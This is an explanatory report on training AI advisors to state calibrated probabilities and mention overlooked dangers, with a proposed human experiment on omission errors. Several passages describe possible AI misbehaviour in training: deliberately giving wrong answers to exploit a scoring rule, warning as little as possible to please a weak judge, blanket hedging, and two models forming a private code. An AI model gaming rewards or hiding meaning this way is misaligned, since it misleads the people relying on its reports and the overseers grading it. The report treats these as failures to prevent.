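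The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and state the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model with probability p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero only when:

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested such penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

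An advisor shouldn't get a neutral score for answering "I don't know." If it declines to estimate the flood risk and the manager leaves the tents where they are, the county still faces an expected loss of $0.7m. Training should instead require a probability every time and grade it.

### How calibrated current models are

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated probability and find the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the fraction of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is perfect, and 0.10 means the stated probabilities were off by about ten percentage points on average.

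The best models now forecast real events fairly well. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested models on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before then. GPT-6 Astra had a calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 0.110, although the two were almost equally accurate. On the 54 questions that people were also betting on, the leading models did about as well as the market price. On weather questions, however, the average forecast score of the eight models that could search was slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time, so a good overall score may not carry over to a county's flood forecasts.

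Models seem to do worse when they judge their own prospects. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. For the 87 problems that turned out to be usable, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Selection explains part of the gap, because a model choosing its most promising problems will pick many whose chances it has overestimated. The estimates still contained information, since a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

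*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports a similar pattern in smaller, older models (GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model). Their risk estimates were often consistently too high or too low, but still ranked the risks in a useful order. The manager can use a correct ranking to choose which threat to read about first, but needs accurate probabilities to decide whether to move the tents. If an advisor overstated a 0.2% flood risk sixfold, the county would spend $0.35m on a move it didn't need.

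No single correction would fix every model, because the errors go in both directions. On 102 chart-reading questions, Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 98% confidence on average and got 84% right, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and got 97% right (Sánchez, 2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*). *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 slightly older models on four-option questions, and five did worse than a program that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Yet on questions that only someone who had been at a particular place could answer, strong models stated about 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that.

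### Scoring a probability

To train a model to state honest probabilities, developers need a score that it can't improve by shading them. Let q be the stated probability, and let a be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two best-known scores are both penalties, so lower is better:

Brier penalty = (q − a)²

logarithmic penalty = −ln(q) if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

If the advisor gives a 30% chance of a storm and one arrives, the Brier penalty is 0.49 and the logarithmic penalty is 1.20. If no storm arrives, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.36.

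Suppose the true probability is p. The event happens with probability p, so the expected Brier penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the advisor states. The term before it is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The advisor therefore gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability, or its best estimate if it doesn't know that. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and the logarithmic penalty is proper too.

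Squaring the error matters because a penalty equal to the plain distance between q and a would have an expected value of p + q(1 − 2p). For any event less likely than not, that is smallest at q = 0, so a model trained on this penalty would report zero risk of flooding.

### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

A scoring rule alone can backfire when the model also chooses its answer. It could answer every question with nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer:

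reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's confidence in it. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0. Using the result for the Brier penalty, an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected reward of:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

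The model maximizes its expected reward by setting q equal to p, which makes that reward p². This is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving up accuracy for calibration.

The logarithmic penalty would break this arrangement. If the model labels its confidence honestly, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer it knows to be wrong would score 0. Below about 65% confidence, the model would therefore score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer. This problem doesn't arise when an advisor forecasts a flood, because the advisor can't swap the flood for an event that is easier to predict.

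Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Method | Right answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on new tasks |
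|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a prompt to reason about uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| The same, with a separate checker | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, no reasoning about uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

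### Prompting and separate checkers

In this experiment, prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered the calibration error by only 0.03 on the original task. The model trained with the calibration reward did far better, even when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis. A county that can only change the instructions to a commercial chatbot therefore shouldn't expect much improvement from asking it to say how sure it is.

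The separate checker, a second model trained to predict whether an answer to a question is right, was a much stronger alternative to the calibration reward. On mathematics, it equalled the calibration reward on calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is expensive to run because it is another large model, but a supplier can add one to an advisor that it can't retrain.

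A check that takes less work is to ask the model the same question twice. Kalai and colleagues (2026) had each model compare two of its own answers and decline to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so it would lower the model's score on an ordinary benchmark. When the questions stated how graders would score errors, the check improved scores at every penalty level.

When a model correctly ranks events by likelihood but gives them the wrong probabilities, developers can adjust those probabilities. If events the model rates at 60% happen 10% of the time, the software can report 10% instead. This adjustment requires a record of outcomes, which exists for storms and heat but not for vehicle attacks.

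### Why training neglects rare threats

Suppose the true flood risk is 1% and the advisor states 0.1%. A tenfold understatement would lead the manager to leave the tents on the low ground. But it adds very little to the Brier penalty. Compare it with an advisor that states 60% for heat illness when the true chance is 50%:

| Error | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flood: 1% stated as 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
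| Heat illness: 50% stated as 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The Brier score treats the error about heat as more than 100 times worse. Under the logarithmic score, the two are of similar size.

The cost-loss rule explains why. The Brier score grades a forecast as if the manager's threshold for acting were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Stating 0.1% instead of 1% changes her decision only if her threshold lies between the two, in less than a hundredth of that range. The campsite's threshold, 0.5%, does lie there. Developers could instead grade each forecast by the cost of the decision it leads to, using many thresholds below 1%. The model would still do best by reporting its probability honestly, because the true probability leads to the cheaper choice at any threshold.

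The same imbalance distorts comparisons between models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about coin-toss events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the others gets an average Brier penalty of about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does modestly better than chance on the coin-toss events gets about 0.1, and so appears better. Calibration error also hides the problem. If forecasts are grouped into ranges ten percentage points wide, as in Wang and colleagues' test, forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 5% all fall in the same group.

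*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasting models trained with different scoring rules. All of them were better calibrated than the original model. The one trained with the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error, and the one trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score. These results mildly support the logarithmic score, but they don't show how either model handled risks near 1%. Developers who use the logarithmic score also have to cap the penalty or forbid forecasts of exactly 0%, because the penalty would otherwise be infinite if the event happened after a 0% forecast.

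A better scoring rule can't make up for having too few floods in the training data. If 99 weekends in 100 stay dry, an advisor that states a 0.1% chance of flooding outscores one that honestly states 1% on every dry weekend, under both the logarithmic and Brier scores. Only a flood reverses this. If the model learns from batches of 100 independent weekends, 37% of the batches will contain no flood, and all of those will push its estimate down. When the model is trained only to forecast floods, the logarithmic score's signal is only about a third stronger than the Brier score's, relative to the random variation. Its main advantage comes when the model is trained on common and rare events together.

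Even 300 weekends without a flood wouldn't rule out a 1% risk per weekend, because at that risk a run that long would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). Equally strong evidence against a 0.2% chance of an attack per festival would take about 1,500 festivals without one.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by grading the advisor against a calculated probability. If the campsite floods in 10 of 1,000 weekends simulated by a river model, the advisor should state about 1%, and the grader can check that figure without waiting for a real flood. But the advisor will also learn the river model's mistakes. Developers can instead train the advisor on a more frequent event that leads up to the disaster, such as the river passing its warning mark. Neither approach helps much with attackers, because developers have no comparable model of how attackers behave.

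### Training on what a listener concludes

A well-calibrated estimate doesn't help if the manager infers a different probability from the advisor's words. Two methods from 2024 therefore account for the reader during training. In LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, one model answers and another plays the listener. Damani and colleagues explain that the first model's reward depends on how confident the listener judges it to be. Linguistic calibration, by Band and colleagues, applies to longer texts and rewards the model when the text helps a reader give calibrated answers to related questions.

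For the festival, a simulated manager would read the advisor's report and state her own probability of a flood, and the scoring rule would be applied to her number instead of the advisor's. Suppose the advisor wrote "remote chance" for a 1% risk and the manager took it to mean 30%, as Dhami and colleagues' participants did. The extra Brier penalty would be 0.084, about a thousand times the extra penalty for stating 0.1%. Training would quickly teach the advisor to write "about 1%".

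Newer methods focus on the number the model states. The reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 has no listener, and neither does the version of it that *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on. Leaving out the listener makes training simpler and easier to check, but the model isn't rewarded for being understood. An advisor that always gives numbers has less need of a listener for conveying likelihoods. A listener would still help with the rest of the message, for example by testing whether the reader notices the deadline or realises that nobody has checked for flood watches.

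The listener in such training is usually another LLM, which is a poor substitute for a county official. Petridis and colleagues found that models assign somewhat higher numbers to probability words than people do, so an advisor trained with a simulated listener could learn wording that misleads a human one. If developers train both models together, the two could develop a private code in which a harmless phrase means 80%.

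People also rely on advice for reasons that have little to do with its wording. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists limited time and attention, experience with the system, confidence in one's own judgement and dislike of effortful thinking. A simulated manager reads every line, has no other work to do and remembers no earlier false alarms. Developers can make it more realistic by having it read only the first two sentences, or by giving it a history of needless evacuations. They need to base these habits on observations of real officials, because otherwise they would be training the advisor to suit their own guesses.

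### Planting dangers in the practice cases

Scoring rules grade only the threats an advisor mentions. To teach it to warn of a flood when the manager has asked about drinking-water taps, developers need cases where they know what it should notice. The proposed design below uses figures from the festival.

Each practice case contains a narrow request and a folder of files. In one version, the site map and river records show that the tents stand on ground that floods. In a second version, the files are the same except that the tents are on a hill. Training rewards the advisor for warning about flooding in the first version and penalizes it for the same warning in the second, so it can't score well by reacting to the word "tents" or by adding a flood warning to everything.

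Let R be the reward for a useful warning, C the charge for a needless one, and d the advisor's estimate of the chance that the danger is real. Giving the warning pays when d × R is greater than (1 − d) × C, or:

d > C / (R + C)

The amounts should reflect the stakes. By the earlier estimates, a useful warning about the campsite saves $350,000, and an extra line costs $7,500 because it distracts from other warnings. The reward is therefore $342,500, and the advisor should warn if it sees more than about a 2% chance that the tents are on ground that floods. For drinking water, where a useful warning saves $29,500, the threshold is about 25%. A flat reward for every planted danger would teach the advisor to treat a loose padlock on the generator as seriously as the flood.

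The share of practice cases that contain a danger also affects the advisor's estimates. Suppose a clue about bad water is ten times as likely to appear in the files when the danger is real. If half of the practice cases contain the danger, the advisor will learn to treat the clue as a 91% chance of danger. If only one real request in 100 involves it, the correct figure is 9%, well below the 25% at which a warning is worthwhile. An advisor trained on too many planted dangers will raise false alarms, so most practice cases should be harmless, or developers should correct for the difference between practice and real use.

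Developers should also vary how hard the danger is to find. Some files could state it outright, while others would show it only if the advisor compared contour lines with old river levels. In some cases, developers should leave out a data source, record the failure in the software's log, and reward the advisor for telling the manager that nobody has checked for flood watches. Fadurudeen's instruction to disclose missing alerts failed, which suggests that asking for this in a prompt isn't enough. A warning should earn the full reward only if it comes before the advice it affects.

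### Automatic graders that miss omissions

Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can provide, so developers often use a second LLM as the judge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a serious weakness in such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They studied AI-written notes of medical consultations, where earlier audits had found that omissions were the most common error. They took accurate notes and removed, added or altered one fact, then had LLM judges read each note alongside the transcript.

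Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note below the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered material. When the flaw was a missing fact, the rate was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. When the judges saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and automatically optimising the prompt for the same open question didn't produce usable detection.

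Their explanation is that "Is anything missing?" gives the judge no text to examine. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did far worse at finding deletions than insertions, even with both the original and edited documents to compare.

A judge with this weakness would train a security advisor poorly. It would give a plan for the taps much the same score whether or not the plan mentioned the flood, so the advisor would not learn to mention it. If the judge also penalized occasional mistaken warnings, the advisor's safest way to score well would be to warn about as little as possible.

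Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two versions:

| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The whole procedure in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

On ten notes where the separate checks and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician agreed with the separate checks every time. But both methods missed most omissions. They did worst when another part of the note still reflected the missing fact, such as a diagnosis that relied on an examination the note no longer recorded. A judge might similarly fail to notice that a festival plan never mentions flooding if its budget includes sandbags.

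In the planted cases, the developer already has the list, so the grader can answer a closed question: "Does the reply warn that the campsite could flood, before it recommends where to put the taps?" This should be much easier than searching for an unknown omission, though developers should check the grader on replies that people have marked. Once the advisor is in use, nobody has such a list, and an automatic judge's failure to find omissions is weak evidence that there are none, so people should review a sample. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

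The open-ended second check in Shin's small test did much better, probably because its hidden findings stood out in a short text, while a missing detail in a long consultation is easy to overlook.

### How the training can go wrong

A perfectly calibrated advisor can still be useless. If the campsite floods on 1% of weekends, an advisor that states 1% every weekend without looking at the river has a calibration error of zero. An advisor that reads the river gauge and states 5% or 0.2% as appropriate also has a calibration error of zero, but only this one tells the manager when to move the tents. By the earlier calculation, that information is worth $175,000 per festival. Training should therefore use a proper scoring rule, never calibration error alone. The advisor that reads the gauge gets a better Brier score, but only by 0.0003, so developers using that score should still watch for blanket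 hedging. Rewarding every expression of doubt would directly encourage such hedging.

Stated confidence may also fail to match the uncertainty inside the model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that it can partly reflect how the prompt is worded. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar tasks, even their trained model's confidences in different answers to the same question added up to more than 100%. Developers can test an advisor for such inconsistency by asking in separate sessions for the chance of a flood and the chance of no flood. The two should add up to 100%, so if the advisor answers 1% and 90%, at least one is wrong.

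Reading a model's confidence from its internal probabilities doesn't easily solve the problem. When Damani and colleagues used the probability that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answer, the calibration error was 0.36, about as bad as the error for its stated confidence. The model's reasoning had usually settled on an answer before the model wrote it. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the model for matching a target based on entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possibilities, instead of grading its confidence only on whether one answer was right.

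A model that is well calibrated on its training tasks can be poorly calibrated on new ones. After Damani and colleagues trained a model with the calibration reward, its calibration error was 0.03 on the training task but 0.21 on new tasks. An average error of 21 percentage points would make a 1% flood estimate meaningless, although errors may be smaller for estimates near zero. In the mathematics experiment, first showing the model 500 worked examples reduced the error on new tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell from 51% to 44%.

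Irrelevant documents can make a model less accurate. Sánchez gave six leading models the same financial questions twice, first with only the relevant documents and then with a full folder that included irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell for all six, by 4 to 18 points. Sánchez works for a company that builds such tests, and some of the conclusions depend on how the grader treated borderline answers, but a county's shared drive is closer to the full folder. An advisor trained on cases with only relevant documents could be confident for the wrong reasons when it works from a shared drive. Developers should therefore include old plans, duplicate maps and last year's emails in the practice folders. They should also measure calibration separately for each kind of threat, since thousands of good heat forecasts would otherwise hide bad flood forecasts in the combined score.

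## Testing the behaviour with human participants

Good scores in training show that an advisor states calibrated probabilities and mentions the flood, but only an experiment with people can show whether a manager who reads its report will move the tents. The answer depends on what the researchers measure.

### What the usual measures capture

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the advice. A manager who agrees with the advisor 90% of the time may be deferring to it, or she may have reached the same conclusions on her own. To tell these apart, researchers often ask people to answer before they see the advice, then count how often those who disagreed switch to match it. This switching rate shows how much the advice influenced people, but not whether it improved their decisions.

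For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If the manager first estimates the flood risk at 0.2%, then sees the advisor's estimate of 1% and revises hers to 0.6%, she has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. That weight is too low if the advisor is right and too high if it has misread the river records.

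All three measures work poorly for long written advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person can accept an LLM's argument without following its recommendation, or the reverse, and that it is unclear which counts as relying on the LLM. They suggest judging whether the person achieved the desired outcome.

Two further quantities come from research on how people detect signals. Sensitivity is how well someone tells danger from safety, and bias is how readily they report a danger. The usual formula for sensitivity, written d′, is:

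d′ = z(share of real dangers reported) − z(share of safe cases reported as dangerous)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detection aid that researchers set up in two ways. One version found 78% of the mines and gave a false alarm on 12% of the trials without a mine. The other found 90% and gave a false alarm on 24%. Both had a d′ of about 2 and were right on 83% of trials, but the second reported mines more readily.

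A list of low-ranked threats could change a manager's bias in the same way. She would protect against more real floods but also move more tents unnecessarily. Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs, so the most useful single measure is decision loss, which is the expected cost of the choices people made minus the expected cost of the best choices available. LeClerc scored the road-salting decisions this way.

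### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

It is easy to ask people how much they trust an advisor, and researchers often do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, 20 of which also collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness. They argue that these ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

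People's confidence in their own checking can be just as misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. They tested the code and looked at its output, but not in the way that would have revealed a hidden defect.

That result is also a reason to be careful about counting clicks. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, found that people who spent less time on the pages and opened fewer of them chose fewer of the right applicants, so checking matters. But giving people information about the system's errors led them to check somewhat more without improving their choices. In a festival experiment, the researchers should therefore record whether the manager opened the river records, as well as how many files she opened.

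### How the same decision gets different labels

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments by three ways of scoring reliance. The traditional view compares the final decision with the advice. The appropriateness view counts only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. The dominance view asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Suppose that moving the tents is the right decision:

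| First plan | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Move | Move | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Move | Move | Move | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Leave | Leave | Leave | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Move | Leave | Leave | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

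A manager who corrects her mistake on good advice therefore shows "appropriate reliance" in one paper and "over-reliance", albeit beneficial, in another.

The two views can also give different rates of over-reliance. Suppose 100 managers receive wrong advice to leave the tents. Forty had already planned to leave them and do so, and 15 of the 60 who had planned to move them change their minds. On the traditional view, 55% over-relied. On the appropriateness view, only the 60 who had planned to move the tents count, and 15 of them, or 25%, relied on the AI wrongly. The second figure better describes the effect of the advice, but the first reflects all 55 campsites left at risk.

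Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice also changes the behaviour being studied, because it is a form of cognitive forcing and may reduce over-trust. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this two-step procedure. Managers usually read the report first, so researchers studying ordinary use should let participants do the same. They should estimate what participants would have decided alone from a separate group with no advisor.

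### When less over-trust costs more

In a hypothetical test of a new cautionary wording, each participant receives one wrong recommendation and one right one. The wrong one is to widen the north gate for $0.4m. The crowd will split evenly between the gates, so the work would prevent only $0.2m of expected loss, $0.2m less than it costs. The right one is to move the tents, which saves $0.35m on average.

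| | Old wording | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the wrong gate advice | 60% | 40% |
| Follow the right flood advice | 80% | 50% |
| Average loss from following wrong advice | $0.12m | $0.08m |
| Average loss from rejecting right advice | $0.07m | $0.175m |
| Total decision loss | $0.19m | $0.255m |

Over-trust falls by a third, but total loss rises by about a third. Researchers who measured only over-trust would miss this harm, as they would with the blanket warning. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so this is a realistic danger.

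### Capturing a danger that the advisor doesn't raise

None of these reliance measures can detect an omission error. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call the habit of treating an AI system's silence as evidence of safety "AI omission trust". They argue that accident records hide this habit. When a doctor misses a tumour that the AI also missed, the record shows the doctor's mistake but not the AI's involvement.

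They also argue that cognitive forcing can't help, because a silent system gives the user no decision at which to stop and think. That applies to a procedure that starts only when an alert appears, but not to a manager who writes her own list of dangers before opening any report. Their paper is theoretical and has no data, but an older experiment shows how to measure the effect.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 Australian medical students prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Every case included one drug that would harm the patient, which the students could discover from the case notes and a built-in drug reference. For some cases, the software warned about the harmful drug. For others, it failed to warn about the harmful drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. For the rest, the students knew they had no warning software.

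| Software | Missed the harmful drug |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% |
| Silent about the harmful drug | 77.8% |

In the cases without software, students missed about half of the harmful drugs, so the software's silence accounts for about 29 percentage points of the 77.8% in the last row. Some of those 29 points may instead be due to the false alarm, which could have drawn attention away from the real danger, so a cleaner design would test silence alone.

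The same figures show when such software is worth having. If it warns about a share s of the dangers and people respond as the students did, they will miss 8.3% of those and 77.8% of the others. They miss fewer than they would alone when:

8.3s + 77.8(1 − s) < 49.1

This holds when s is above about 41%. Software that catches most dangers therefore reduces omissions overall, even though it makes people worse at finding the dangers it misses. The threshold would be higher if people became less watchful as the software improved.

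Lyell and colleagues told every student that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check with the drug reference, but these instructions did not prevent the effect.

Qualified professionals make omission errors too. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions. For four patients with cancer, a sham AI reported a normal result. The radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan for 2.7% of these cases without the AI and for 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented its results. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each percentage is based on about 20 readings. In another study, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third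 of the omissions researchers had planted.

A festival experiment needs the same features. The danger has to be visible in the case file, because otherwise missing it would not fairly count as an error. Participants must choose freely among many actions, because asking "Would you move the campsite?" would remind them of the flood. A control group must do the task without the advisor.

### The rare-target problem

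People are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates among untrained searchers can exceed 40% when targets appear in a tenth of images or fewer.

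Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation for why searchers miss more targets when targets are rare: they demand more evidence before reporting one, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. They therefore raise fewer false alarms as well. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that searchers look directly at fewer objects.

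The data closest to the festival's probabilities come from a mobile game in which players inspect luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The vehicle attack, at 0.2%, is nearly as rare as the second group. Reading a folder of plans differs from scanning a picture, so the percentages won't apply exactly, but a manager who has prepared 50 dry festivals has the same reason to stop looking early.

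Laboratory experiments usually remove this difficulty by making targets common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the standard laboratory task, where half the trials contain a target, with breast screening, where three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. Half of Bernstein and colleagues' X-rays showed cancer, and half of the trials with the mine-detection aid had a mine.

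A 50% rate makes people watchful, which hides omission errors, and it makes alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in use. When half the trials contain a mine, 87% of the more cautious aid's alarms are correct. If one trial in 100 contained a mine, the same aid would find 0.78 mines and raise about 12 false alarms per 100 trials, so only 6% of its alarms would be correct. Whether people learned to act on every alarm in the laboratory or to ignore alarms at work, the habit would lead to mistakes in the other setting.

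Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce these misses, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. An experiment on omissions should therefore avoid practice cases full of hidden dangers, because these would make participants unusually alert for the rest of the session.

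### A study built on the festival

The proposed study compares four versions of the advisor and a control group. Every version gives probabilities, expected losses and a recommendation for the main threats. The versions differ in whether they add a statement of analytic confidence and a short section on low-ranked threats.

| Confidence statement | Section on low-ranked threats | Participants |
|---|---|---|
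| Absent | Absent | 76 |
| Present | Absent | 76 |
| Absent | Present | 76 |
| Present | Present | 76 |
| No advisor | No advisor | 76 |

A computer randomly assigns each participant to a group. Participants play a county emergency manager preparing for a series of public events. For each event, they receive a folder with a site map, weather and river records, a police note, the organiser's plan and the advisor's report, if they have one. They choose from a menu of 20 priced precautions and can write in others. The menu stays the same for every event so that it doesn't hint at a particular danger. Participants can change their choices until time runs out, because someone who has skipped the campsite ten times may skip it again out of habit.

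The session starts with four training events. The advisor is right about all four, and participants see the result of each decision. This gives them a reason to trust it, as a good record would in real use. Twelve scored events follow, with no feedback:

- On eight events, the advice is right.
- On three events, the advice is wrong, and the folder contains the evidence against it. For example, the advisor recommends closing a gate that the site map shows to be the main way out.
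- On one event, the advice about the main threats is right, but the tents stand on low ground beside a river. This is the critical omission trial.

In the critical trial, the river records show that the campsite has flooded before. Only the versions with the extra section mention flooding, in a line below the main list: "Flooding at the campsite: about 1%, with a loss of $70m. Moving the tents costs $0.35m." In versions that also have confidence statements, the line adds that the upstream gauge is offline.

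Each person gets only one critical trial because anyone who notices a missing danger will probably start looking for others. This trial appears at a random point between the seventh and eleventh events, after participants have settled into a routine. One event in 12 is still far more than one in 100, so the study will probably understate how often managers miss such dangers at work.

The confidence statement has to help participants judge whether the advice is right. The advisor expresses low confidence on two of the three events with wrong advice and two of the eight with right advice, and gives the reason each time. Participants can use 20 seconds of their time for a check, such as a call to the gauge operator. The advisor's 73% accuracy on these 11 events is lower than a county should accept, but a more accurate advisor would give too few wrong recommendations to study.

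Six events have a four-minute limit and six have a two-minute limit, for a total of 36 minutes. The critical trial always has the two-minute limit, because a hurried manager is most likely to stop at the main list. In a pilot, the researchers should shorten or lengthen the folder until about a quarter of people without an advisor miss the flood. The danger is too well hidden if nearly everyone misses it, and an advisor's silence can do little harm if nobody does.

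Participants receive a bonus based on the expected cost of their decisions, so luck doesn't affect their pay. Unnecessary precautions also reduce the bonus, because otherwise participants would buy every precaution available.

### Outcomes and debriefing

Before collecting any data, the researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing the outcomes they will analyse and how they will score them. The main outcome is the omission error on the critical trial. A participant avoids it by moving the tents or taking any other step that would keep campers safe from a flood. Lyell and colleagues similarly didn't count an error if the student had made a harmful dose safe.

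The other outcomes are total decision loss over the 12 events, how often participants follow wrong advice, how often they reject right advice, and how much they spend on precautions that aren't worth their cost. The software also logs whether they opened the river records. Participants answer a short questionnaire on trust at the end, so that it can't influence their decisions. The researchers can then see how poorly the trust participants report predicts their behaviour.

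The researchers have to conceal the purpose of the study, since participants who know that it concerns missing dangers will search for them. Lyell and colleagues presented their task as a test of software under development, which would suit the festival too. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of their six radiologists, who hadn't fully believed the cover story. With a larger sample, the researchers would do better to ask everyone what they thought the study was about, then report the results with and without those who guessed. If one version of the advisor makes people more suspicious than another, dropping those who guessed could distort the comparison.

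Afterwards, the researchers explain the deception, show each participant the flood evidence and correct the three wrong recommendations. The corrections matter most for working managers, who might otherwise apply a false rule about gates in their own county.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose 40% of participants miss the flood without the section on low-ranked threats, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 25%. Let a be the first rate, b the second and m their average. The number of people needed in each compared group is:

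n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With a = 0.40, b = 0.25 and m = 0.325:

n = [1.96 × 0.662 + 0.84 × 0.654]² / 0.15² ≈ 152

Half of the people who see the section also see confidence statements, as do half of those who don't. The researchers can therefore combine two cells of 76 on each side, comparing 152 people who see the section with 152 who don't. The four versions need 304 people, and the control group brings the total to 380. Recruiting about 420 would allow for one in ten not finishing.

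The result depends strongly on the size of the effect, and much less on the starting rate:

| Omission errors without the section | With the section | People per compared group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 152 |
| 40% | 30% | 356 |
| 78% | 63% | 144 |

The last row starts from roughly the rate that Lyell and colleagues found when the software stayed silent.

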